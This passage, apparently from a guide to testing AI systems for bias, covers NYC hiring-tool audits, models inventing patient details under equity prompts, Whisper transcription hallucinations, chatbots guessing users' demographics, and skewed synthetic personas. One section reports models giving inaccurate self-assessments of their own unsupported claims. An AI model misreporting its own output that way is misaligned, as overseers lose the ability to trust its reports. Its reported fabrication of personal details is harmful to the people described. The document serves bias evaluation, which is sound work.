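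Seventy-five percent of the audit reports used historical data and 16 percent used test data. The researchers could not identify the data source in the rest. One set of test data consisted of scores from a random number generator, so it could not show how the tool treats applicants.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from sex alone. Missing information makes the ratios uncertain in both directions, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if everyone with missing information belonged to it:

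lowest rate = selected / (applicants + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

If 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. These limits assume that all 50 were women and that either none or all of them advanced. With the men's rate held at 50%, the women's impact ratio (their rate divided by the men's) could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Under this extreme assumption about missing data, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

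### Compliance and enforcement

Nobody knows how many employers break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage applications. The law may not cover some of that software, and the researchers may have missed some audits because the city keeps no public register.

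The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did little to find out. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the department had received few complaints, that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for this work.

The number of complaints was weak evidence. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's information line misrouted 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools, so those calls never reached the department.

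The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. They concluded that enforcement was ineffective, and that the department had neither followed its own review procedure nor consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. According to DLA Piper, the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

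The law remains in force, and enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits and more complete ones, but the current rule would still let an employer publish a pooled ratio that reveals little about its own shortlist.

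## Medical questions: patient details that the model added

The tests on care records and résumés changed a personal attribute already in the input, but a model can also add one that was never there. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (Mardian and Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens when a prompt asks for attention to equity, as guidance on medical AI increasingly recommends. When one such sentence followed a medical question, the share of answers that introduced a demographic attribute missing from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. Most of these additions did no harm, but a few misdescribed the patient or led the model to a wrong answer.

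### Four versions of each question

Mardian and Liu drew on four medical question sets. Three are multiple-choice, and the fourth asks for a yes, no or maybe about a research abstract. Each model answered every question in four versions:

500 questions × 4 sets × 4 versions × 47 models = 376,000 answers

The first version was the question alone. The second added a nonsense instruction, such as to avoid "aerodynamic shortcuts". The third added a neutral medical instruction to reason from evidence and avoid common diagnostic errors. The fourth added an equity instruction, such as to account for disparities affecting racial and ethnic minorities and LGBTQ+ patients. The three kinds of instruction were similar in length and structure.

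The results from the nonsense and neutral versions show that the content of the equity instruction caused most of the rise. Any unexpected instruction might have prompted irrelevant remarks, but the rate stayed at 0.7% with the nonsense version. A longer, more clinical prompt might also have drawn out more background of every kind, but the equity instruction produced far more additions than the neutral version in every model, with a median of 18 times as many.

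All 47 models added more demographic attributes with the equity instruction, though some kinds of model did so much more than others.

| Type of model | Average rate with the equity instruction |
|---|---|
| Leading commercial models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% |
| Cheaper commercial models | 34% |
| Large open models | 26% |
| Medium open models | 35% |
| Small open models | 37% |
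| Models tuned for medicine | 19% |

The leading commercial models had the highest rate, so choosing a model from the top of a leaderboard would not have avoided the problem. However, that group included only four models. Mardian and Liu suggest that a model may treat the equity instruction as a request for demographic content, so models that follow instructions well would add more of it. They have not yet tested this explanation by examining the models' internal activations.

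### How two LLM judges counted the additions

An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled any demographic attribute in each answer that the question had not stated. It also recorded whether the attribute described the patient or a population, whether the statement was factually correct, and whether it had influenced the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rechecked possible serious cases more strictly.

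The second check greatly lowered the rate. According to the study, 91% of the additions were general statements about a population. The remaining 9% would be about 3% of all answers, but the stricter judge confirmed that the model had attributed a detail to the specific patient in only 0.71% of answers. Mardian and Liu regard the confirmed figures as close to a minimum. Their reference labels came from one person, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models tested, so the exact rates are less certain than the finding that they rose sharply.

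### Harmless mentions and altered answers

| What the model did | Share of answers with the equity instruction |
|---|---|
| Added a demographic attribute that the question had not stated | 33.1% |
| Changed its answer because of the addition | 2.4% |
| Relied on a stereotype | 0.90% |
| Attributed a detail to the specific patient | 0.71% |
| Made a factually incorrect demographic statement | 0.28% |
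| Both attributed a detail to the patient and changed its answer | 0.25% |

Of the additions, 68% were correct facts about how common a disease is in some group, and they did not affect the answer. A doctor might find these facts irrelevant, but they are not invented details about the patient. The abstract describes the additions in general as "in effect rewriting who the patient is", which is too strong for most of the 33.1%. Only the 0.71% clearly fit the definition of a fabricated attribute.

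An answer can still go wrong when the model doesn't add a patient detail. In one example from the study, a 40-year-old woman has a painless, growing swelling in her neck, symptoms of an overactive thyroid, and a normal result on a blood test for inflammation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly chose silent thyroiditis with the question alone and with both control instructions. With the equity instruction, it considered disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women", although the question hadn't mentioned her race, and incorrectly switched to Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

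When an added detail changed the answer, the new answer was wrong 99.8% of the time. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because a judge looking for the cause of an answer may be more likely to attribute it to an irrelevant detail when the answer is wrong.

### Why accuracy barely changed

Average accuracy fell from 72.8% without the instruction to 72.0% with it, or from 728 to 720 correct answers per 1,000 questions. The judges attributed about 24 changed answers per 1,000 to details the model had added, and nearly all of these changes were towards a wrong option. If all 24 answers had previously been right and nothing else had changed, only 704 would have remained correct. Some of the 24 must therefore have been wrong already, or other answers must have improved, but an accuracy score shows only the net result.

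The score is even less sensitive to patient details that the model added. Answers with such a detail were right 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the rest. They made up only 0.71% of answers, so the difference lowers the overall score by about 0.1 points. A model can call the patient poor and still choose the right drug on a multiple-choice test, but if that description appears in a medical record, the next reader may believe it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that assumptions in a model's explanation can influence how a clinician sees a patient even if the final answer stays the same.

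### When a prompt stresses one attribute

The wording of the equity instruction had a large effect. Averaged over the 47 models, the rate of additions ranged from 14% to 56%, and the mildest wording had the lowest rate. Long instructions about social determinants of health, such as income and housing, led the models to attribute the most details to the specific patient. An organisation that wants an equity instruction can therefore reduce the risk by testing several wordings.

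Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, found a related trade-off in summaries of medical research. They collected 44 systematic reviews on children, adults or older adults. A systematic review combines the results of many studies. Three models wrote an abstract for each review from the abstracts of its underlying studies, about 1,200 in all. The researchers used two prompts, one that did not mention age and one that named the age group and asked the model to keep it in mind.

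The researchers extracted every age-related description from each summary and from the published review's own abstract, then compared the two lists:

share retained = descriptions in both / descriptions in the published abstract

share invented = descriptions only in the summary / descriptions in the summary

The age prompt produced more specific descriptions, such as "healthy elderly men and women", which help a doctor decide whether the evidence applies to a patient. With this prompt, the open model Qwen2.5 retained 93% of the descriptions in reviews about adults, up from 78%. But its score for invented descriptions also rose, from 0.74 to 1.14 for adults and from 0.58 to 2.06 for children. The formula defines this score as a share, which cannot exceed 1, so the published scores do not match the formula and are reliable only for showing whether invention rose or fell. GPT-4.1 Nano instead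 retained fewer descriptions of adults with the age prompt (62%, down from 81%) and invented fewer for older adults.

In its summary of a review about helping young adults stop smoking, the model mentioned prisoners. The published abstract did not mention them, but the model had worked from the underlying studies, and one of those might have included prisoners. To show that a model invented a detail, a tester has to check the text the model received, not just the published abstract.

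### The case for fairness instructions

Organisations have good reason to try such instructions. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes how Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models' recommendations changed with the patient's race, housing, income or LGBTQIA+ identity without a medical reason. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* also found widespread gender and racial bias, and reported that changing the prompt showed promise as a remedy.

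Young and Matthews (2026) tested such a remedy in *EQUITRIAGE*. Five models rated the urgency of 9,346 emergency cases in a test that swapped the patient's gender and first name. One prompt told the models to consider only clinical severity and ignore demographics. With the plain prompt, Gemini 3 Flash rated the woman's case as less urgent than the man's 1.34 times for every time it did the reverse. The fairness instruction reduced this ratio to 1.10, and the model agreed with human ratings as well as before.

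Even in this successful case, the rating changed in 11.7% of pairs, so the changes became more balanced but not rarer. The instruction made two other models far more sensitive to gender, with the share of pairs given different ratings rising from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral Small 3.2 and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. Young and Matthews asked the models to disregard demographics, while Mardian and Liu asked them to consider disparities, so one study's results do not directly apply to the other's instructions.

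Another common suggestion is to ask the model to reason step by step. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, changed the patient's race and sex in 286 published cases. Across three models, they found ten significant differences in accuracy by race. None of these differences appeared with a step-by-step prompt. But they made 216 comparisons by race without correcting for multiple comparisons, and chance would produce about 11 significant results. The study is therefore weak evidence that the models were biased, and weak evidence that step-by-step prompts reduce bias. In Young and Matthews's study, step-by-step prompts reduced agreement with human ratings in all five models and made four of them more sensitive to gender.

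*SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) also found that prompts warning about bias did not make small and medium-sized models more accurate. The evidence supports trying a fairness instruction if the organisation tests its own model with that instruction for both unequal treatment and added patient details.

### Invented speech in transcripts

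Transcription software was inventing personal details before equity prompts became common. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. In April and May 2023, they used it to transcribe 13,140 short recordings twice. The speakers included people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text tends to change from run to run, so they looked for passages that differed between the two runs and were longer than the human transcript. They checked these passages by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 recordings. The method misses any invention that was the same both times.

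The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and 38% of those contained something harmful, such as violence, a false relationship or a made-up health condition. Invented text was more common in recordings of speakers with aphasia (1.7%, compared with 1.2% for other speakers), probably because their speech has longer pauses.

*Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press report, quotes a speaker who mentioned "two other girls and one lady". Whisper's transcript added "um, which were Black", a comment on race that the speaker had not made.

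The usual measure of transcription quality does not distinguish this from an ordinary mistake:

word error rate = (substituted + inserted + deleted words) / words spoken

Whisper left out the "um" and inserted three words. In a 1,000-word interview, those three words add 0.3 percentage points to the error rate, the same as three misheard words that any reader could correct. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six transcription services in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*. Whisper had the third-best error rate for speakers with a mild type of aphasia, but it was also the only service in which they found invented passages. Of the 56 they confirmed, 53 were in transcripts of people with aphasia. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the comparison may not apply to the services' current versions.

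### Later findings on transcripts and clinical notes

OpenAI's updates seem to have helped. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 produced invented text. But Whisper still has trouble with audio that contains no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjusting the model's internal activations reduced the rate on another set of clips from 86.88% to 27.33%. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), developers have also trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults can spread to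 those models.

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a medical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, many of them acted or scripted. Of the 565 notes they examined, 31.3% contained at least one confirmed error. Invented names and sexes were the second-largest group, with about 49 distinct errors. In one consultation, the patient gave his name as John Smith, but the note described a 32-year-old woman. In another, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as Gemzar, the name of a chemotherapy drug.

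The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would often supply the name and sex in a real clinic. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

### Checking the output against the source

These studies suggest a basic check for fabricated attributes. A tester lists every personal attribute in everything the model received, including instructions and any data that the software inserted. The tester then lists every personal attribute in the output, with the exact words that express it. Any attribute found only in the output is an addition, and a person judges each one.

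In this invented example, the source note describes a 58-year-old man who takes tablets for high blood pressure and whose wife collects his prescriptions.

| Output | Support in the source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "58-year-old man" | Stated | Correct |
| "Married" | Implied by "his wife" | Reasonable inference |
| "High blood pressure is more common among Black adults in the US" | None | General remark; check its relevance and its effect on the advice |
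| "He may skip doses because he has no insurance" | None | Fabricated attribute |

A program could easily flag "married" and the missing insurance in the same way. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that treating everything absent from a transcript as invented penalises sound clinical inference. An LLM judge can help find possible errors, but its verdicts depend heavily on its instructions. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review the same possible errors, it confirmed 9.3% with a strict instruction and 79.0% with a lenient one. Human reviewers also need a written standard, and it helps if two of them judge some of the same cases.

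To find out whether an instruction causes the additions, the tester can run the same cases without it and with a neutral instruction of similar length. Small samples will often miss the most serious additions. If a model attributes an invented detail to the patient in 0.71% of answers, the chance of seeing none in n answers is:

(1 − 0.0071)ⁿ

For 100 answers, this is about 49%. The tester would need to check about 420 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

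The organisation also has to keep the source. Burke and Schellmann reported that Nabla, whose Whisper-based tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits, erased the original audio for data safety reasons. A doctor could still compare the note with the transcript, but if Whisper had invented a sentence, both would contain it.

The check works only when a source describes the person. When a model invents a whole patient, the tester has to compare many such patients with base rates in the real population. Assumptions about the user need yet another test. A model can also rely on an attribute without mentioning it, so the tester has nothing to list, though a swap test can sometimes reveal that reliance.

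## Chatbots and personas: what models assume about people

In two common uses of language models, a tester has no description of a person to check the output against. A chatbot may make assumptions about a user who has revealed little or nothing. A model may also have to invent a person, such as a typical customer for a marketing team or a patient for a medical exam.

### Guessing who asked a neutral question

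*DAIQ* (Demographic Attribute Inference from Questions), by Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), tested whether models will guess who is asking a question that contains no clues. The test used 212 everyday questions from six domains (education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology), leaving out any with names, pronouns or cultural references. Eighteen models had to say whether the person asking was male or female, Black or white, and urban or rural, and whether they had a low or high income and level of education.

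The questions give no evidence for any of this, so the right response is to decline. Panda and colleagues accepted "unknown", "cannot be determined" or anything equivalent as a refusal, and counted the rest as guesses:

response rate = questions for which the model named a group / all questions

The ideal rate is zero, and GPT-5 came close on all five attributes. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 were near 100%. Some models guessed only certain attributes. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rarely guessed race or gender but guessed the person's education for more than 95% of the questions.

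The models mostly guessed dominant groups: male, white, high-income, urban and highly educated. GPT-4.1 Mini named a gender for 210 questions and chose male for 157 of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with 82 female guesses and 57 male ones. The reasons given were often stereotypes. For a question about what to know before a cruise, one model chose "female" because it associated women with planning holidays in advance. The only reason given for choosing "male" was often that it was statistically common.

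### What a forced guess can predict

The prompt listed two options for each attribute, instructed the model to decide on the best one, and did not offer "unknown". A high response rate therefore partly measures how closely a model follows instructions. When Panda and colleagues told the models to answer "unknown" if there were no clear clues, and not to rely on stereotypes, guesses about race and gender almost disappeared, but some guesses of high education remained.

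Lopsided guesses are also weaker evidence of bias than they look. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users are men and the model has to guess each user's gender. If it always says "male", it will be right 60% of the time. If it says "male" for a random 60% of questions and "female" for the rest, it will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always saying "male" is therefore the best strategy, even though many of the users are women.

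An organisation needs to know whether such assumptions affect a model's normal answers, when nobody has asked it to guess. Panda and colleagues tested this in three models by comparing each model's normal answer with the answers it gave when told that the user was a man or a woman. They used software that measures how far apart two texts are in meaning. The normal answer was usually a little closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. On questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 from the male version and 0.96 from the female one.

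The differences went in the same direction in all three models, but they were small, and the topic could explain them. A question about mutual funds might lead a model both to guess "male" and to write like a finance magazine, even if the guess had no effect on the answer.

Testers can also look for assumptions in how a model does a task, which is closer to real use than asking it to guess about people. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, had models rate how polite or offensive texts were, then examined which groups of human raters the models resembled. They also told models to answer as a person of a certain age or gender, and compared the results with those from placebo prompts, such as one about living in house number 5. The demographic prompts noticeably influenced the ratings.

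### Four labels for claims about a user

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures what models assume about users while carrying out a task. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model receives only three facts, written as casual remarks. It must then write a dating profile, plan a weekend, write a letter of recommendation, choose a birthday gift, describe the user's home, or identify what stresses the user most.

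An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, split each response into separate claims about the user and gave each claim one of four labels. In one invented example, a user has told a chatbot "I drive a night bus", "My knee is bad again" and "My sister is visiting on Saturday", and now wants ideas for the weekend.

| Claim in the response | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You work nights" | Grounded | Restates what the user said |
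| "You may want to avoid long walks" | Reasonable | One common-sense step from the bad knee |
| "Like most drivers, you love a fry-up" | Stereotype | Relies on an idea about bus drivers in general |
| "You haven't seen your sister for months" | Fabricated | Nothing the user said supports it |

The labels depend on evidence, whether or not a claim happens to be true. If this driver does love fried breakfasts, the claim is still a stereotype, because the model had no way of knowing. Sun and colleagues call stereotype and fabricated claims over-inference:

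over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims about the user

The rate in the example is 2/4, or 50%. If the response also mentioned that the user drives a bus and has a sister, the rate would fall to 2/6, or 33%, even though both unsupported claims would still be there. A tester should therefore report the number of unsupported claims as well as the rate.

To check the judge, one person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. The person's labels matched the judge's exactly for 89.8% of those 400, and matched on whether the claim was over-inference for 95.0%.

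### How often models went beyond the evidence

All 12 models had high rates of unsupported claims, from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. On average, 31.1% of claims were fabricated and 10.5% were stereotypes, so a test for stereotypes alone would have missed most of the unsupported claims. The small differences between models are less certain, because the judge comes from the same developer as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate, and Sun and colleagues did not repeat the test with another judge.

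The task made more difference than the model.

| Task | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Main source of stress | 39.8% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% |
| Birthday gift | 27.0% |

The overall rate therefore depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose. The prompt about the home invited a guess by asking what the model thought the home looked like, though the model had never seen it. The judge also counted details that the request itself implied, such as that someone who wants a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the rates for such tasks are an upper limit. The letters of recommendation are harder to excuse, because they credited users with achievements, such as mentoring junior colleagues, that an employer would take as fact.

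MirageBench also gives some evidence on whether direct questions predict unprompted behaviour. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list and justify the inferences they could reasonably draw from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% incorrect. The comparison with the task results is rough, because a claim can be unsupported without being incorrect. But it suggests that models are more careful when asked to explain their inferences, whereas the DAIQ form pushed them to guess. Testing a chatbot's ordinary responses is more reliable than either kind of direct question.

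### Guesses that stay in a stored profile

Many chatbots now keep notes about users between conversations. A wrong guess in a single response may do little harm, but once it is in the notes, the model can treat it as something the user said and base further guesses on it. For example, if the model wrongly guessed that the bus driver eats fried breakfasts, it could record "poor diet" in the driver's profile and start giving unwanted health advice.

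In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues ran eight rounds of conversation and had each model update a profile after every round. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed at about 15. GPT-5.5 removed only 0.4% of its entries per round. At that rate, about 97% of the entries from the first round would remain after the eighth (0.996⁷).

In one conversation, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round. It kept this entry after the seventh round, when the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because the user later contradicted it.

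The pilot covered only two fictional users and instructed the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. It counted all inferred attributes, including reasonable ones, so it does not show how many of the 125 were unsupported. The differences between models are more informative than the totals because all the models had the same instructions.

Sun and colleagues recommend marking each entry as stated by the user, inferred from specific evidence, or generated without evidence. An organisation could then delete the entries without evidence and ask users to confirm the inferred ones.

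### Asking a model to check its own claims

An easy safeguard would be to have the model check itself. After each task, the models in MirageBench labelled the claims in their own responses with the same four labels the judge used.

| Model | Over-inference by its own labels | Over-inference by the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
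| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

A buyer who trusted these self-reports would choose Qwen3-8B, the worst of the 12 according to the judge. The rank correlation between the self-reported and judged rates of over-inference was −0.60, so models with lower self-reported rates tended to have higher judged rates. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, so there may be no real relationship. Sun and colleagues think some models apply the labels more strictly than others.

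Self-reports are more useful for comparing responses from the same model. If a tester picks one response with an above-average amount of over-inference and one with less, Qwen3.6 Plus's own labels would rank the two correctly about 83% of the time. Qwen3-8B's labels would do so about 58% of the time, little better than chance. Once an organisation has tested how well self-reports work for its own model, it can use them to decide which responses a person should review first.

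### Which inferences users accept

Even a well-supported inference can be unwelcome. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users rated 215 of the inferences. The users were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

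Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that users found both intrusive and surprising. It was 3.17 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising, and 4.82 for those that were neither. Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. The tool treated a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about one user, and another user's single request as a habit. But 15 accurate inferences also made people uncomfortable, including one about legal records related to gender identity.

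Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. The average was 3.75 if the chatbot company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the user's behalf.

The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI. They chose about half of the inferences themselves, and the tool added the ones it rated most sensitive, so the percentages do not measure how often inferences are unwelcome in general. ChatGPT may also store different inferences from those the tool produced.

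Sun and colleagues' figures suggest that a model could stop over-inferring and still personalise its answers. About a quarter of the claims in their test restated what the user had said, and about another third were reasonable inferences. A model that dropped every stereotype and fabrication would therefore keep about 58% of its claims, and the bus driver would still get a plan without long walks. Sun and colleagues argue instead that removing over-inference would mean removing personalisation, because so few of the claims were restatements.

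A claim about a person with no evidence behind it is fabrication, but an organisation also has to decide which supported inferences to use. Suggesting a short walk because the driver has a bad knee is helpful. Recording the driver as disabled and passing that to an insurer would be a serious overstep, even though the knee is some evidence of disability. A chatbot can also be useful without assuming anything about the driver, for example by saying "If you like football, there is a match on Saturday."

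### Comparing invented people with a base rate

When the task is to invent a person, no single result is wrong. A heart failure patient can be a man or a woman. The fault, if there is one, is in the mix, and a tester can find it by generating many people with the same request and comparing them with the base rate, which is how common the attribute is in the real population:

gap = observed share − base rate

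Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 cases of heart failure. It made 901 of the patients men, although men are only about 50% of real patients, so the gap is 90.1 − 50 = 40.1 percentage points. The standard error shows how much the observed share would vary by chance if the model matched the base rate:

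standard error = √(base rate × (1 − base rate) / number of people)

The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. The gap is 25 times as large, so chance cannot explain it. With only 20 cases, the standard error would be about 11 points, and a tester could easily miss a gap of 20 points. The formula does not cover differences caused by how the request is worded, so a tester should try several wordings.

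A gap in percentage points can make the effect on a small group look minor. If a group makes up 12% of real workers and 3% of invented ones, the gap is −9 points. A group that makes up 75% of real workers and 66% of invented ones has the same gap, but the smaller group has lost three-quarters of its expected share and the larger one about an eighth. Dividing the observed share by the base rate captures this difference, giving 0.25 for the smaller group and 0.88 for the larger.

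### Personas for 41 occupations

Designers and marketers use personas, fictional profiles that represent a type of customer or user. In *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models to generate profiles of US workers in 41 occupations and compared them with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They report more than 1.5 million profiles, although their stated sample sizes add up to about 1.27 million. Either number is large enough to measure the gaps between the profiles and the official figures.

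On average, the models underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The gaps were much larger in some occupations. All four models made almost every housekeeper Hispanic, overstating the real share by about 48 points. Mistral Medium overstated the share of biologists who are Asian by 87 points.

The models also exaggerated existing gender differences, with too few women in mostly male jobs and too many in mostly female ones. For all four models combined, the researchers estimated that the share of women in a typical occupation was 6.1 points too low. When they estimated each model separately, the share was too low only for Gemini 2.5, by 7.6 points. It was too high by 10.7 points for GPT-4, 9.1 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 6.9 for Mistral Medium. A company that relied on the combined figure to correct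 GPT-4's personas would have raised a share of women that was already too high.

The researchers used only one prompt, so different wording might change the gaps.

### Patients invented for medical teaching

Teachers use short fictional cases, called vignettes, to show students how a disease presents. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, established the method that most later tests copy. They wrote ten prompts asking GPT-4 for vignettes, ran each prompt 100 times for each of 18 conditions, and compared the patients with US figures for each disease. They had calculated in advance that 1,000 vignettes per condition would be enough to detect a gap of 7 points. GPT-4 consistently exaggerated differences between groups. For example, 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients were women, compared with about 66% in reality.

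Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found the same pattern in OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Condition | Group | Share in OLMo's vignettes | Share of real US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | Women | 98% | 64% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Women | 94% | 76% |
| Sarcoidosis | Black patients | 69% | 37.6% |
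| Hepatitis B | Asian patients | 74% | 21.1% |

OLMo is open, so Ahsan and colleagues could change its internal activations. While the model was processing the name of the disease, they replaced some of the activations with those for the word "Male" and amplified them. The model then made every sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis patient a man. This shows where the model encodes the patient's gender, but the vignettes, which had included almost no men, now included no women and were no more realistic. A simpler remedy is to draw each patient's sex and race at random from the base rates and then have the model write the case, much as the NHS England team did with allergies in its synthetic notes.

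Newer models have not clearly improved. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 36,000 vignettes on two models trained to reason at length. At least one racial group was more than 20 percentage points from its real share in 14 of 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4 in the original study. The prompts were not identical, so this is better evidence that models haven't improved than that they have got worse. But Krieger and colleagues found some improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of 15 heart conditions, by an average of 30 points, and GPT-4o did so in 11, by an average of 19.

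### Which base rate is right

One objection to all these comparisons is that someone who asks for a single patient may want a typical example, and the most typical sarcoidosis patient is a woman. A model that always gives the most common answer will make every patient female even if 64% of real patients are women, just as always guessing "male" was the best strategy in the DAIQ test. Docking and colleagues accept that models may be producing typical cases. But a teacher who generates 50 cases would still get a misleading set.

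The objection also cannot explain the results for hepatitis B, because only about a fifth of real patients are Asian. Here the model may be confusing the group with the highest rate of a disease with the group that makes up most of its patients. Suppose a group is 6% of the population and has four times the disease rate of everyone else. Its share of patients is:

(0.06 × 4) / (0.06 × 4 + 0.94 × 1) = 20%

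The group is at much higher risk, but four in five patients belong to other groups. Docking and colleagues read a sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no figures for the groups' shares.

Even when a tester wants a realistic mix, people can disagree about which population to use as the standard. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* compares simulated patients with the 2021 UK census, in which 49% of people are male. GPT-3.5's simulated patients were 64.7% male, and those from a GPT-4 model were 92.8% male. The census is a reasonable standard for patients in general, but not for people with a condition that affects one sex more often.

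Base rates also vary by country. Krieger and colleagues put the male share of US patients with high blood pressure at about 49%. The Chinese figure in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* is 42.4%, so a set of vignettes that matches the US would have too many men for China. (The model from Baidu in that study was far from both, at 79.2%.)

Differences in how race and ethnicity are categorised can themselves create gaps. US labour statistics also count Hispanic workers under a race, most often white, while a model may describe the same person only as Hispanic. That probably explains part of the 31-point shortfall of white workers in the persona study. It would also help explain why the four average gaps add up to −11 points instead of roughly zero.

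The hardest disagreement is over whether personas should match reality. Van der Linden and colleagues treat the labour statistics as a description of the workforce and warn that they reflect past discrimination. A careers website might deliberately show more female engineers than there are, so that girls can picture themselves in the job. A company testing its software on invented customers needs a set that resembles its real ones, with enough people from small groups to reveal faults that affect those groups. The organisation should choose the base rate for its purpose before it generates any personas, because afterwards it could easily pick the one that makes the model look best.

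## Building a test set from past cases: a worked example

An organisation can learn much more about a model by testing it on the organisation's own records. This usually means building an internal evaluation set, a collection of test cases from past work with agreed standards for a good answer. The example below uses an invented housing charity and invented figures. The charity receives 20,000 requests for help a year and wants a language model to summarise them. It has to choose between two models, A and B, which are close together on public leaderboards.

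### The decision the summary feeds

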